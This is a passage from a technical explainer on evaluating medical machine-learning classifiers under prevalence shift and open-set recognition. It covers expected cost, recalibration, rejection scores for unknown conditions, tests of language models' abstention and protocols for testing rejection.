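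With its threshold set to catch 90% of neoplastic images, the winning model had a positive predictive value of 32.0% on the full set but a median of 3.5% on the resampled sets. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lower proportion of neoplastic images in the resampled sets. A predictive value of 32.0% on the full set implies that the model flagged about 27% of normal images. With 100 normal images for every neoplastic one, that rate gives a predictive value of 3.3%.

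The winner came first in 60% of the resampled sets and the runner-up in 30%, so the ranking was less stable than a single league table would suggest. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because every set contained the same normal images and the organisers sampled images rather than patients.

### Reweighting the measures instead

A researcher can keep the whole archive and weight each patient instead of discarding cases. To imitate a prevalence of 2% in the archive above, each patient with pneumonia gets a weight of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and each patient without it gets 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09. The 90 correct alerts then count as 18 and the 90 false ones as 98, as they would at a real prevalence of 2%. The estimate of sensitivity still uses all 100 cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives versions of accuracy and net benefit that use these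 weights after correcting the scores for the new prevalence.

*An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recalculates its performance measures for prevalences from 5% to 15%, holding sensitivity and specificity at their observed values. It states that this does not replace validation in other populations.

For a fixed threshold, reweighting gives the result that resampling would approach as the number of draws grows, without the sampling noise. Resampling is still useful for showing how much the results would vary in an audit of realistic size, and for testing procedures that use the new sample itself, such as a prevalence estimator.

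### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average harm per patient from the model's decisions. If c_ij is the cost of making decision j for a patient with diagnosis i, P_i is the frequency of diagnosis i, and R_ij is the share of those patients who receive decision j, then

EC = Σ c_ij · P_i · R_ij,

where the sum runs over all diagnoses and decisions. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends entering the deployment prevalence as P_i and estimating R_ij from the test data as they stand.

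Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is nine times as costly as a false alert, and correct decisions cost nothing. At a prevalence of 10%, the running model's expected cost is

9 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18.

Alerting on every patient and alerting on none both have an expected cost of 0.90. Dividing the model's expected cost by the lower of the two gives the normalised expected cost, here 0.20. A value above 1 means the hospital would do better to ignore the model.

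Accuracy is 1 minus the expected loss when every error has a loss of 1. Net benefit also follows from the expected loss. If a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alert has a loss of 1/9, the expected loss is 0.02, and subtracting it from the prevalence of 0.10 gives the net benefit of 0.08 found earlier.

### Which measures depend on prevalence

The table compares the running model at its usual threshold with the same model at a higher threshold, where sensitivity is 75% and specificity is 97% (invented figures). Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between alerts and diagnoses, both coded as 0 or 1.

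| | 2%, usual | 2%, higher | 10%, usual | 10%, higher | 30%, usual | 30%, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expected cost | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

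Of these metrics, only balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence. F1 is better at the higher threshold when prevalence is 10% and at the usual threshold when it is 30%, although the model is the same. The threshold with the lowest expected cost also changes with prevalence, but that change follows from the costs the hospital has stated for missed cases and false alerts. At 2% prevalence there are few cases to miss, so false alerts account for most of the total cost.

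At 10%, F1 and expected cost disagree, because only expected cost counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alert. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for this kind of evaluation and advises against F1-type scores and the Matthews correlation.

Another remedy is to calculate each measure as if the classes were equally common. *Mind your prevalence!* does this for the Matthews correlation, which would then be 0.80 for the running model at its usual threshold, whatever the prevalence. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that any measure adjusted this way becomes independent of prevalence.

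Metrics that don't depend on prevalence are useful for comparing test sets, but they don't measure how often alerts are false, which clinicians need to know. The example model has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 at prevalences of both 2% and 30%, but five in six of its alerts are false at 2%, compared with about one in five at 30%. The RARE25 winner had an AUROC of 0.92 on the full test set, but at realistic prevalence an endoscopist using it would see about 28 false alerts for every correct one. Jaspers and colleagues therefore consider it essential to report predictive value at a required sensitivity, along with its uncertainty.

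Prevalence can change which model looks best. On the full test set, the RARE25 winner had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. At a ratio of 100 to 1, two other teams shared first place on that measure in 98% of the resampled sets. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* recommends publishing both the raw figures and those adjusted to the intended setting, along with the assumptions behind the adjustment.

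### The 30-task experiment

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of prevalence shift in medical imaging, in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained classifiers for 30 tasks and resampled the deployment images at imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. The imbalance ratio is the frequency of the most common class divided by that of the rarest, so with two classes a ratio of 10 means that about 91% of images are in one class and 9% in the other.

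They compared three ways of handling the scores. The first leaves them alone. The other two adjust the logit z, which for two classes is the logarithm of the predicted odds:

- Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T. It makes all scores more or less extreme by the same factor.
- Affine scaling replaces z with az + b. The researchers fitted it on development cases, weighting each class by its deployment frequency divided by its development frequency. This requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no new diagnoses.

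The prior-odds correction for label shift adds a constant b to the logit. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, b = ln(9/49) = −1.69, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.16. Temperature scaling divides the logit by T, so it leaves that score at 0.50 for every T because its logit is 0.

In the experiment, the calibration error of uncorrected scores grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not solve the problem. Affine scaling with prevalence weights kept the error low over the whole range and led to better decisions than using uncorrected scores.

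As prevalence changed, thresholds tuned on development data differed more from the best deployment threshold. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation measured in development also became poor predictors of their values in deployment. Part of this is unavoidable, because F1 and the Matthews correlation depend on prevalence. If the ratio of cases without pneumonia to cases with it rose from 1 to 10, the running example model's F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.62 and its Matthews correlation from 0.80 to 0.61, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. Expected cost was a more reliable predictor because the researchers calculated it with the deployment prevalence.

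The shifts were simulated with P(X|Y) held fixed, so the results show how well the correction can work when its main assumption holds and the new prevalence is known. It is likely to work less well in a hospital that has to guess the prevalence, or where patients with the same label have different features from those in the training data.

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (2026) shows what can go wrong with a tuned threshold. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues classified images of single blood cells, half of them infected, and chose the threshold that maximised F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. On the test set, this raised sensitivity from 91.4% to 97.0% and F2 from 0.93 to 0.96, but lowered specificity from 98.4% to 91.6%.

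If only 1% of cells were infected and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, F2 would be 0.70 at the original threshold and 0.37 at the tuned one. The positive predictive value at the tuned threshold would fall from 92% in the balanced test to about 10%. Dehbi and colleagues say that predictive values must be recalculated for local prevalence, but the choice of threshold also depends on prevalence.

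### Later evidence on recalibration

Godau's group, including Ferrer, published an expanded workflow in 2025. According to Jaspers and colleagues, it treats prevalence as most important in recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment. The RARE25 winners, from the German Cancer Research Center, used the group's affine recalibration to prepare their model for the expected ratio of 100 to 1. Their win is little evidence of how well the method works, however, because affine scaling with a positive scale factor a keeps the scores in the same order, and all three of the challenge's measures depend only on that order.

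*RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* offers better support. In this study, 26% of development cases were malignant, against 48% of test cases. Temperature scaling had improved calibration on the development data but could not account for the higher prevalence in the test set. A prior-shift correction then reduced calibration error on the test set, both overall and for malignant cases. However, the study covers only one pair of cohorts, which may have differed in more than prevalence.

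Iqbal and colleagues corrected Jev's scores with a prevalence estimated without labels. This reduced its calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two text datasets where it was initially worst calibrated. Recalibrating on labelled development data reduced the error much more. For the models they tested, the existing calibration error mattered more than the error added by the shift.

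### Reading the results

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC should stay the same at every prevalence, apart from sampling noise, and the prior-odds correction should restore calibration to its original level each time.

A change in accuracy alone therefore does not show that the model has become worse. At the higher threshold in the table, accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.90 as prevalence rises from 2% to 30%, although sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A real change in sensitivity or specificity at a fixed threshold means that the test condition was not pure label shift. In a resampled test, the most likely cause is a sampling mistake. At a second hospital, P(X|Y) has probably changed, as when a new scanner causes threshold drift. The comparison must use the original scores, because recalibration effectively moves the threshold.

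One RARE25 team's AUROC fell from an average of 0.95 in cross-validation to 0.77 on the organisers' validation images. The training images came from two hospitals, while the validation and test images came from 12. A change in prevalence could not have caused the fall, but overfitting to the 158 neoplastic training images might have contributed.

Before attributing poor calibration at a new hospital to the shift, evaluators also need to know how well calibrated the model was before the move. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* found that a released model greatly overestimated the risk of all 11 of its component heart conditions at a second hospital. The model did the same on its own benchmark data, where its average predictions ranged from 26% to 40% for conditions that affected between 0.4% and 19.5% of patients. The error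 was therefore in the released model and had little to do with the change of hospital.

### A model recalibrated by its intercept only

The simplest recalibration adds a constant b to every logit and leaves a at 1. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it on a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of the children at the development hospital in Suzhou and in 43 of 443 (9.7%) at a second hospital in Fuzhou.

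Before recalibration, the number of aneurysms in Fuzhou was 0.21 times the number predicted. Afterwards the ratio was 1.00, which was guaranteed because the researchers chose the constant using those same patients. The AUROC stayed at 0.69.

Oversampling is a likelier cause of the original error than the difference in incidence between the hospitals, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. The researchers had oversampled aneurysms to 49% of the training data, and the model's average prediction in Fuzhou was about 46%, nearly five times the actual incidence of 9.7%. A model calibrated at an incidence of 2.4% would have predicted too few cases there.

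The calibration slope also helps check whether a constant is enough. It is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. Before recalibration it was 0.94 in Suzhou and 0.72 in Fuzhou, and it barely changed afterwards. That suggests more than a label shift, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval in Fuzhou ran from 0.35 to 1.09, which includes 1. Label shift is also doubtful because the model's most influential input is the time to diagnosis, and late diagnosis probably helps to cause aneurysms.

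Recalibration lowered the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, from 0.241 to 0.089. Predicting a risk of 9.7% for every child would have scored 0.088. For risk thresholds between 7% and 22%, the recalibrated model still had a higher net benefit than treating every child or treating none.

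## Open-set recognition: patients with a condition the model was never taught

When patients arrive with conditions the model was never taught, the population has changed, as it does in covariate shift and label shift. The model then has to classify patients with known conditions and reject the others, a task called open-set recognition.

Suppose the developers retrain the model to sort chest X-rays into three classes (pneumonia, heart failure and healthy lungs), using an archive with no cases of tuberculosis. The hospital then starts to see patients with tuberculosis.

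### Why the model must choose a known disease

For each class i, the last layer of a neural network produces a number z_i, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the K known classes. As Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, point out, these probabilities add up to 1 for every input, and the usual rule picks the largest. A film of tuberculosis therefore has its full 100% shared among pneumonia, heart failure and healthy lungs.

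It helps to read the outputs as conditional probabilities. For a known class i,

P(Y = i|x) = P(Y = i|x, known) · P(known|x).

The softmax estimates the probability of each condition, assuming the patient has one of the conditions in the training data. The training data contain no information about how often that assumption holds for new patients, because every patient in them had a known condition. If the model gives a certain kind of film a score of 0.90 for pneumonia, but half the patients with such films now have tuberculosis, which the model was never taught, the true chance of pneumonia given such a film is only 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45.

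The corrections for covariate shift and label shift cannot supply the missing factor. Importance weighting fails because the archive has no tuberculosis films to weight. The prior-odds correction fails because the model predicts no probability for tuberculosis to adjust. Recalibration can lower the 0.90 probability of pneumonia, but only by raising the probability of heart failure or healthy lungs.

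### A classifier that can reject

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, state the problem formally. The labels in training run from 1 to K. In deployment they run from 1 to K + 1, where K + 1 stands for every unknown condition at once. The common solution combines a classifier f(x), a score s(x) that is high for familiar inputs, and a threshold τ:

g(x) = f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, and "unknown" if s(x) < τ.

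Developers usually have no patients with unknown conditions, so they set the threshold on known classes alone:

1. Set aside patients with known conditions who played no part in training.
2. Calculate the score for each of them.
3. Place τ so that a chosen share, often 95%, score above it.

If the films of known conditions stay the same, the model will then reject about 5% of patients with those conditions. The procedure does not estimate how many unknown cases the model will catch. Zhao and colleagues describe a popular variant that sets τ at the lowest score of any known case. A single badly exposed film can lower this threshold so far that the model accepts almost every unknown case.

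Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, which the model was never taught. A threshold set to accept 95% of patients with known conditions rejects about 49 of the other 980. If it also rejects 12 of the 20 tuberculosis patients (an invented figure), doctors have about 61 films to review, and about one in five shows tuberculosis. The model gives the other eight tuberculosis patients one of the diagnoses it was taught.

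### Four scores

The maximum softmax probability is the largest p_i. It needs no extra computation, because the model already produces it.

The energy score uses the logits z_i before the softmax rescales them. The energy is E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_i). Familiar inputs have low energy, so the score is s(x) = −E(x).

The other two scores measure distance between features. A film's features h(x) are the numbers inside the network that summarise it, usually those that enter the last layer. With μ_i for the average features of class i and C for the covariance matrix that the classes share, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

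M(x) = min_i (h(x) − μ_i)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_i).

The covariance matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where known patients vary a lot. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h(x) to the kth closest development patient. Both distances are large for unfamiliar films, so the model rejects a film when the distance exceeds the threshold.

This example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, takes the three logits as features. The class averages are (8, 3, 0) for pneumonia, (3, 8, 0) for heart failure and (0, 0, 8) for healthy lungs. Each logit varies independently with a standard deviation of 2, so M(x) is the squared Euclidean distance divided by 4. The nearest-neighbour score uses k = 2 and an archive of five films: (9, 3, 1), (8, 5, 0), (6, 5, 1), (5, 7, −1) and (0, 0, 8).

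| Film | Logits | Maximum softmax (reject below 0.70) | Energy score (reject below 5) | Mahalanobis (reject above 7.8) | Neighbour distance (reject above 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pneumonia | 8, 4, 1 | 0.98 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Pneumonia resembling heart failure | 6, 6, 0 | 0.50, reject | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Tuberculosis, first patient | 4, 0, −3 | 0.98 | 4.0, reject | 8.5, reject | 7.1, reject |
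| Tuberculosis, second patient | 9, −3, −6 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 18.3, reject | 10.0, reject |

The maximum softmax probability gets three of the four wrong. It cannot separate the typical pneumonia from the first tuberculosis film, because their logits differ by a constant 4 and the softmax depends only on differences between the logits within each film. The energy score also depends on the logits' overall size. Wang and colleagues observe that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features than familiar ones, and both the energy score and the largest logit reflect this difference.

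The second tuberculosis film has one very high logit, so its energy score is similar to those of films showing known conditions, but no known patient has a similar combination of features. The Mahalanobis distance works well when the features of each class form a single oval cloud. The neighbour distance doesn't need that shape, but the hospital has to store the features of many development patients to use it.

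The example favours the distance scores. A tuberculosis film with logits (8, 4, 1) would pass all four tests, because the network represents it exactly as it represents typical pneumonia. Zhao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to this kind of overlap between unknown and known classes, and consider it inherently difficult to deal with.

Developers can reject patients using a score that is not a probability and still report calibrated probabilities for the patients they accept. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, ODIN, which divides the logits by a very large temperature to separate known from unknown inputs. They warn that the resulting score may no longer be meaningful as a measure of confidence.

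Earlier work tried to give unknown classes their own probability. OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, measures how far each class's training cases lie from the class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new input far from the averages, it lowers the known-class scores and calculates a score for "unknown" from the reduction. It rejects the input if "unknown" scores highest or if the highest known-class score falls below a threshold. According to Sun and Dong, researchers dropped this approach in many later methods because of the computation involved, and a plain softmax score with a threshold is still widely used.

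### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

| Task | What it should flag | Does it classify the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | A condition absent from training | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Any input unlike the training data | Usually |
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a defined normal | No |
| Outlier detection | Odd cases in a dataset already collected | No |

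If a chest X-ray showing pneumonia comes from a new scanner, flagging it is correct for an out-of-distribution detector because the image is unfamiliar, but rejecting it is an error for an open-set model that was trained on pneumonia.

Yang and colleagues define out-of-distribution detection more narrowly, so that most of it, like open-set recognition, looks for new classes. On that definition, the two fields differ mainly in how they build their tests. Researchers in open-set recognition hold out some classes of one dataset, while those in out-of-distribution detection bring in other datasets. But Yang and colleagues accept that developers of high-risk systems such as medical classifiers may want to reject any input that departs from the training data.

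A hospital may want a model to reject both new diseases and known conditions in unfamiliar images, but the two call for different responses. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, suggest sending known conditions in unfamiliar images to a specialised model. In the one model whose scores they plotted, unrelated photographs overlapped heavily with both new diseases and unfamiliar medical images, so users could not tell from a low score alone why an image had received it.

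Ordinary low confidence is a different problem. In the table of scores, the model scores pneumonia and heart failure similarly for the second film, and a doctor needs to decide between these two known diseases. The top score for each tuberculosis film is very high, so a rule that refers only uncertain cases would refer the second film and miss both tuberculosis films.

Some models reject unknown structures and also learn to recognise them during deployment, which *MEOW* (2026) calls "open-world recognition".

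### When known frequencies change as well

An outbreak can raise the frequency of pneumonia in the same winter that tuberculosis appears. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, define open-set label shift to cover such cases. The frequencies of the known classes may change, one new class may enter, and P(X|Y) stays fixed within every known class. The new patients' inputs then follow the mixture

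p_dep(x) = Σ q_j · p(x|Y = j) + q_new · p_new(x),

where q_j is the new frequency of known class j. The old data supply p(x|Y = j), and the new patients' unlabelled films supply p_dep(x). The hospital must work out the frequencies and the appearance of the new disease, p_new(x).

Without a further assumption it can't. In the earlier label-shift example, an alert rate of 26% fitted a pneumonia rate of 20%, but it also fitted 10% pneumonia plus 10% of an unfamiliar disease. Garg and colleagues prove that a solution requires some set of inputs that the new disease never produces, and that the known classes must be distinguishable within that set. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two such sets can imply different frequencies. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

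- **Strong positivity.** Each known class produces some inputs that neither the other known classes nor the new disease ever produces.
- **Separability.** The new disease never produces an input that a known class produces, and the known classes are distinguishable from one another.

An archive that contains only pneumonia and healthy lungs can illustrate strong positivity. Suppose 30% of pneumonia films show a pattern that nothing else causes, 60% of healthy films are clear, and all other films are hazy. Among 1,000 new patients, 45 films show the pattern, 480 are clear and 475 are hazy. Then 45/0.30 = 150 patients have pneumonia and 480/0.60 = 800 are healthy, which leaves 50 with a new disease. These 50 patients account for the excess hazy films, since pneumonia and healthy lungs would produce only 105 + 320 = 425 of the 475.

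For any input x, the frequency q_j is at most p_dep(x) / p(x|Y = j). Under strong positivity, the smallest of these ratios equals q_j, so the analyst does not need to know in advance which patterns qualify. For pneumonia, the ratio is 0.15 for the special pattern and 0.68 for hazy films.

These estimates are sensitive to the assumption. If 10 of the 50 patients with the new disease also show the pneumonia pattern, the pattern appears in 55 films. The estimate for pneumonia rises to 183 patients, and the estimate for the new disease falls from 50 to 17.

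With real images, nobody can list the patterns, so Garg and colleagues work with classifiers. Their method, PULSE, has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative frequencies of the known classes among the new patients.
2. Resample the old patients to match those frequencies.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the resampled old patients from the new ones, and use it to estimate the share with the new disease.

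If d(x) is the second classifier's estimate of P(known|x), f_j(x) the original model's probability for class j, and w_j the ratio of that class's new relative frequency to its old one, the final probabilities are

P(Y = j|x) = d(x) · w_j f_j(x) / Σ w_k f_k(x) and P(new|x) = 1 − d(x).

This supplies the factor missing from the softmax. In the example, d(x) for a hazy film is 425/475, or 0.89, so the chance of the new disease is about 11%. A simpler method estimates each known class's frequency separately and assigns the remainder to the new disease. Garg and colleagues found that this method's errors build up across the classes and that it grossly underestimates the new disease's frequency.

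The method needs a batch of unlabelled films from the new period, so it cannot help with the first tuberculosis patient, whereas a rejection threshold can. The method also relies on films of known diseases looking the same as before, so after a change of scanner it could misclassify altered pneumonia films as a new disease.

### Which patients count as unknown?

**A catch-all "other" class** is a useful addition to a rejection threshold but can't replace it. A patient with tuberculosis belongs in "other" by definition, so no unknown class has arrived, but P(X|Y) has changed for "other". A network that learned "other" from tumours and collapsed lungs won't necessarily put tuberculosis there. Yang and colleagues report that training with collected examples of unknown inputs can greatly improve detection, but that performance depends on how closely those examples resemble what appears later.

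In a yes/no pneumonia model, whether tuberculosis is an unknown class depends on what "no pneumonia" means. If it covers everyone without pneumonia, a patient with tuberculosis has a known label and should not trigger an alert. An alert would be an ordinary false positive, like those caused by heart failure under label shift. But if the development patients in that class all had healthy lungs, and doctors read the output as "healthy", tuberculosis is an unknown class and either output misleads them. Developers have to record which patients the class contained, because its name is not enough to distinguish these cases.

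A new subtype of a known disease is an unknown class only if it has its own label, as with the new strain discussed under label shift. Ju and colleagues train on "normal" and "pneumonia" and treat COVID-19 pneumonia as unknown. In a hospital that records every pneumonia under one label, "pneumonia" would be the correct output for a COVID-19 pneumonia patient's film, and a rejection would be an error. A separate label makes sense if COVID-19 patients need isolation or different drugs, but it also makes the task harder because the unknown disease resembles a known one. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this difficulty in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

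The formal definition gives each patient one label, so there is no correct answer for a patient who has both pneumonia, which the model was taught, and tuberculosis, which it was not. Rejecting the film loses a correct finding of pneumonia, while accepting it hides the tuberculosis. Two known diseases can also cause problems, because a softmax may split its probability between them and produce a score of 0.50, as in the second row of the score table.

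Multi-label models avoid splitting probability between findings by giving each finding its own yes/no probability, so several can be high or all can be low. Yang and colleagues mention JointEnergy, a version of the energy score for such models that sums log(1 + exp(z_i)) over the findings. A strong pneumonia signal therefore raises the score of the whole film, which makes an additional unknown disease easier to miss.

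### Models that receive their list of labels at use

An image-text model learns from images paired with written descriptions. To use it, the hospital supplies a written list of conditions, and the model measures how similar the patient's image is to each. The list can omit a condition the model has learned about or include one it cannot recognise.

*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) uses such a model for six findings, including scoliosis and goitre, for which it has no labelled examples. The paper calls these findings out-of-distribution, and they are unknown classes by the definition used for a fixed classifier. However, the model had already been trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, which may well mention scoliosis, so the findings may not be new to it.

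In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore define "unknown" separately for each model. A concept is unknown for an image if the similarity between the two is at or below the model's threshold. To set the threshold, they record the highest similarity between each of 2,000 background images and any of 553 concept phrases. They use the 1,901st smallest of these values, so that only about 5% of comparable background images would match any phrase. Across 37 models, the share of everyday and invented images recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. The definition requires someone to name the concept first, which is impossible for a disease that nobody has described.

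The usual rejection score for these models depends on the list too. Ju and colleagues use maximum concept matching, which applies a softmax to the similarities s_j after dividing them by a temperature T:

s(x) = max_j exp(s_j/T) / Σ exp(s_k/T).

With similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 and T = 0.01, the score is 0.99. Adding a synonym of the first condition, also with a similarity of 0.25, lowers the score to 0.50, although the film, the model and the largest raw similarity are unchanged.

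Language models have the same problem when the correct diagnosis is missing from the options. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave nine model configurations 70 case descriptions, each with a list of candidate diagnoses. In 18 cases, the list omitted the correct diagnosis. In those cases, a rule that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 would have accepted at least one wrong answer from six of the nine configurations. The researchers attribute this to how Jev and similar models spread their probability over the listed options, which can give the least implausible one a high score.

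Adding "None of the above" as an option helped little. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate model, never chose it in the 18 cases whose list lacked the right diagnosis, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of them. A small model called Laya chose it in nine, but also in 32 of the 52 cases whose list contained the right diagnosis.

In a larger study, Jev was better at detecting that the correct answer was missing. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 model configurations. Jev chose "none" about 66% of the time, whereas it never did so in the 18 rheumatology cases. The wrong options in those cases were probably more plausible, since other AI systems had proposed them as diagnoses. When Du and colleagues kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain,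 Jev abstained on fewer than 5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a percentage point.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often models reject all the diagnoses they are offered. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct diagnosis from difficult published cases and left three wrong ones. GPT-5.2, since superseded, chose "None of the Above" in about half of the cases, but "I don't know" in only a quarter. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when asked directly and on 1% when the prompt included worked examples. An abstention rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

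A hospital can also ask the model a separate yes/no question about each diagnosis. Du and colleagues do this and then rescale the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1, which improved the selection of reliable answers for Jev but not for every model. Rescaling removes the evidence that the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. If the "yes" probabilities are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01, every listed diagnosis looks unlikely, but after rescaling the first has a probability of 0.83. A threshold applied to the original 0.10 would reject the list.

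## Testing a model on unknown conditions

To test whether a model rejects unfamiliar conditions, researchers need patients with a confirmed diagnosis that was absent from the training data. They can withhold rare diagnoses or a common one from training, or add patients from another dataset to the test set. Adding patients is easiest because it needs no retraining, but those patients usually differ from the others in scanner, hospital or age as well as in diagnosis.

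### Withholding rare diagnoses

Many conditions are missing from a training archive because they are rare, so rare diagnoses make realistic unknowns. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 skin cases photographed at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as the known classes. The other 199 conditions, some with a single case, made up about a fifth of all cases.

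Roy and colleagues split the rare conditions into three non-overlapping groups: 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test. The model could learn from the training group what unlisted conditions tend to look like. The final test then used conditions not used in training or tuning. If the tuning and test groups had shared conditions, the developers might have chosen settings that happened to suit those conditions.

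They also dropped cases with more than one diagnosis. This excludes patients who have both a known and an unknown condition, but such patients exist in practice. The test is harder than practice in another respect, since a deployed model would also receive cases of some of the rare conditions it was trained on.

### Leaving out one known class at a time

Rare diagnoses supply few patients. A common diagnosis supplies many, and researchers can make it unknown by training a new model without it. For the chest X-ray model with three classes (pneumonia, heart failure and healthy lungs), one round has four steps:

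1. Choose a class, say heart failure, and remove every patient who has it from the training data, including those whose films carry another label as well.
2. Train the model from the start on the two remaining classes.
3. Set the rejection threshold as described earlier, using separate patients from those two classes.
4. Test the model on new patients from the two classes and on patients with heart failure.

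The next round leaves out pneumonia, and the last one leaves out healthy lungs. Results can vary a great deal between rounds, so an average alone is not enough.

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with withholding rare diagnoses. The data are 11,296 fifteen-second windows of brain-wave recordings from 206 patients with epilepsy. The four seizure types with at least 12 patients are the known classes. The four rarer types, including absence and myoclonic seizures, are treated as unknown in every round. Each round also leaves out one of the four known types, so every model is tested on both rare unknown types and a common one.

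The study put 60% of the patients with known seizure types into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing, with no patient in more than one group. It excluded four patients who had both known and rare seizure types. It ran the procedure three times with different random splits.

A pretrained network complicates the second step. The network in the seizure study had already learned from a large archive of unlabelled recordings, including some from 30 of the study's 206 patients. This overlap matters little for the rare seizure types, because the archive included only one of the 17 patients who had them and none of those patients' seizure recordings. Developers who start from a commercial model may have no way to check for such overlap.

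### Near and far unknowns

*Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (Ge and Wang, 2021) describes three levels of difference between known and unknown images. For a model of skin conditions, the unknown could be another skin condition, an image from another medical field such as a photograph of the retina, or an everyday photograph. In practice, a patient may have a rare disease, a clinician may select the wrong type of image, or a user of an unsupervised online service may upload an irrelevant picture.

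Near unknowns resemble the known classes in content or style, and far unknowns do not. For the pneumonia model, a chest X-ray showing tuberculosis is a near unknown and a knee X-ray is a far one. A model that flags knee X-rays as unknown may still fail to flag tuberculosis. That failure is more dangerous, because a doctor would notice if the model had been given a knee X-ray.

Researchers differ on what counts as an unknown condition. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) test a model that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. They count CT scans as near unknowns because they expect the model to be unreliable on CT. The scans show people from the same study with the same diagnoses, so strictly this is an acquisition shift with no unknown class.

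### Measures of rejection

The AUROC for detecting unknown conditions is the probability that a random case of a known condition gets a higher familiarity score than a random case of an unknown one. It does not measure whether the model diagnoses the known conditions correctly.

The open-set classification curve takes both into account. For each threshold τ it plots two quantities:

- CCR(τ), the correct classification rate, is the share of known cases that the model accepts and classifies correctly.
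- FPR(τ), the false positive rate, is the share of unknown cases that the model accepts.

CCR and FPR both rise as the threshold loosens. When the model accepts everything, FPR is 1 and CCR equals the model's ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve is the probability that a random known case is classified correctly and scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so it cannot exceed the accuracy. In the seizure study, accuracy on the known types averaged about 0.65 over the four rounds. Perfect rejection of unknowns would therefore give an area of about 0.65, and random scores about 0.32. The best method reached 0.47 on the rare types.

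The third measure is the false positive rate at a fixed acceptance rate, usually 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive, and the meaning changes with it:

| Positive class | Where the threshold goes | What the false positive rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The model accepts 95% of known cases | The share of unknown cases it accepts |
| Unknown | The model rejects 95% of unknown cases | The share of known cases it rejects |

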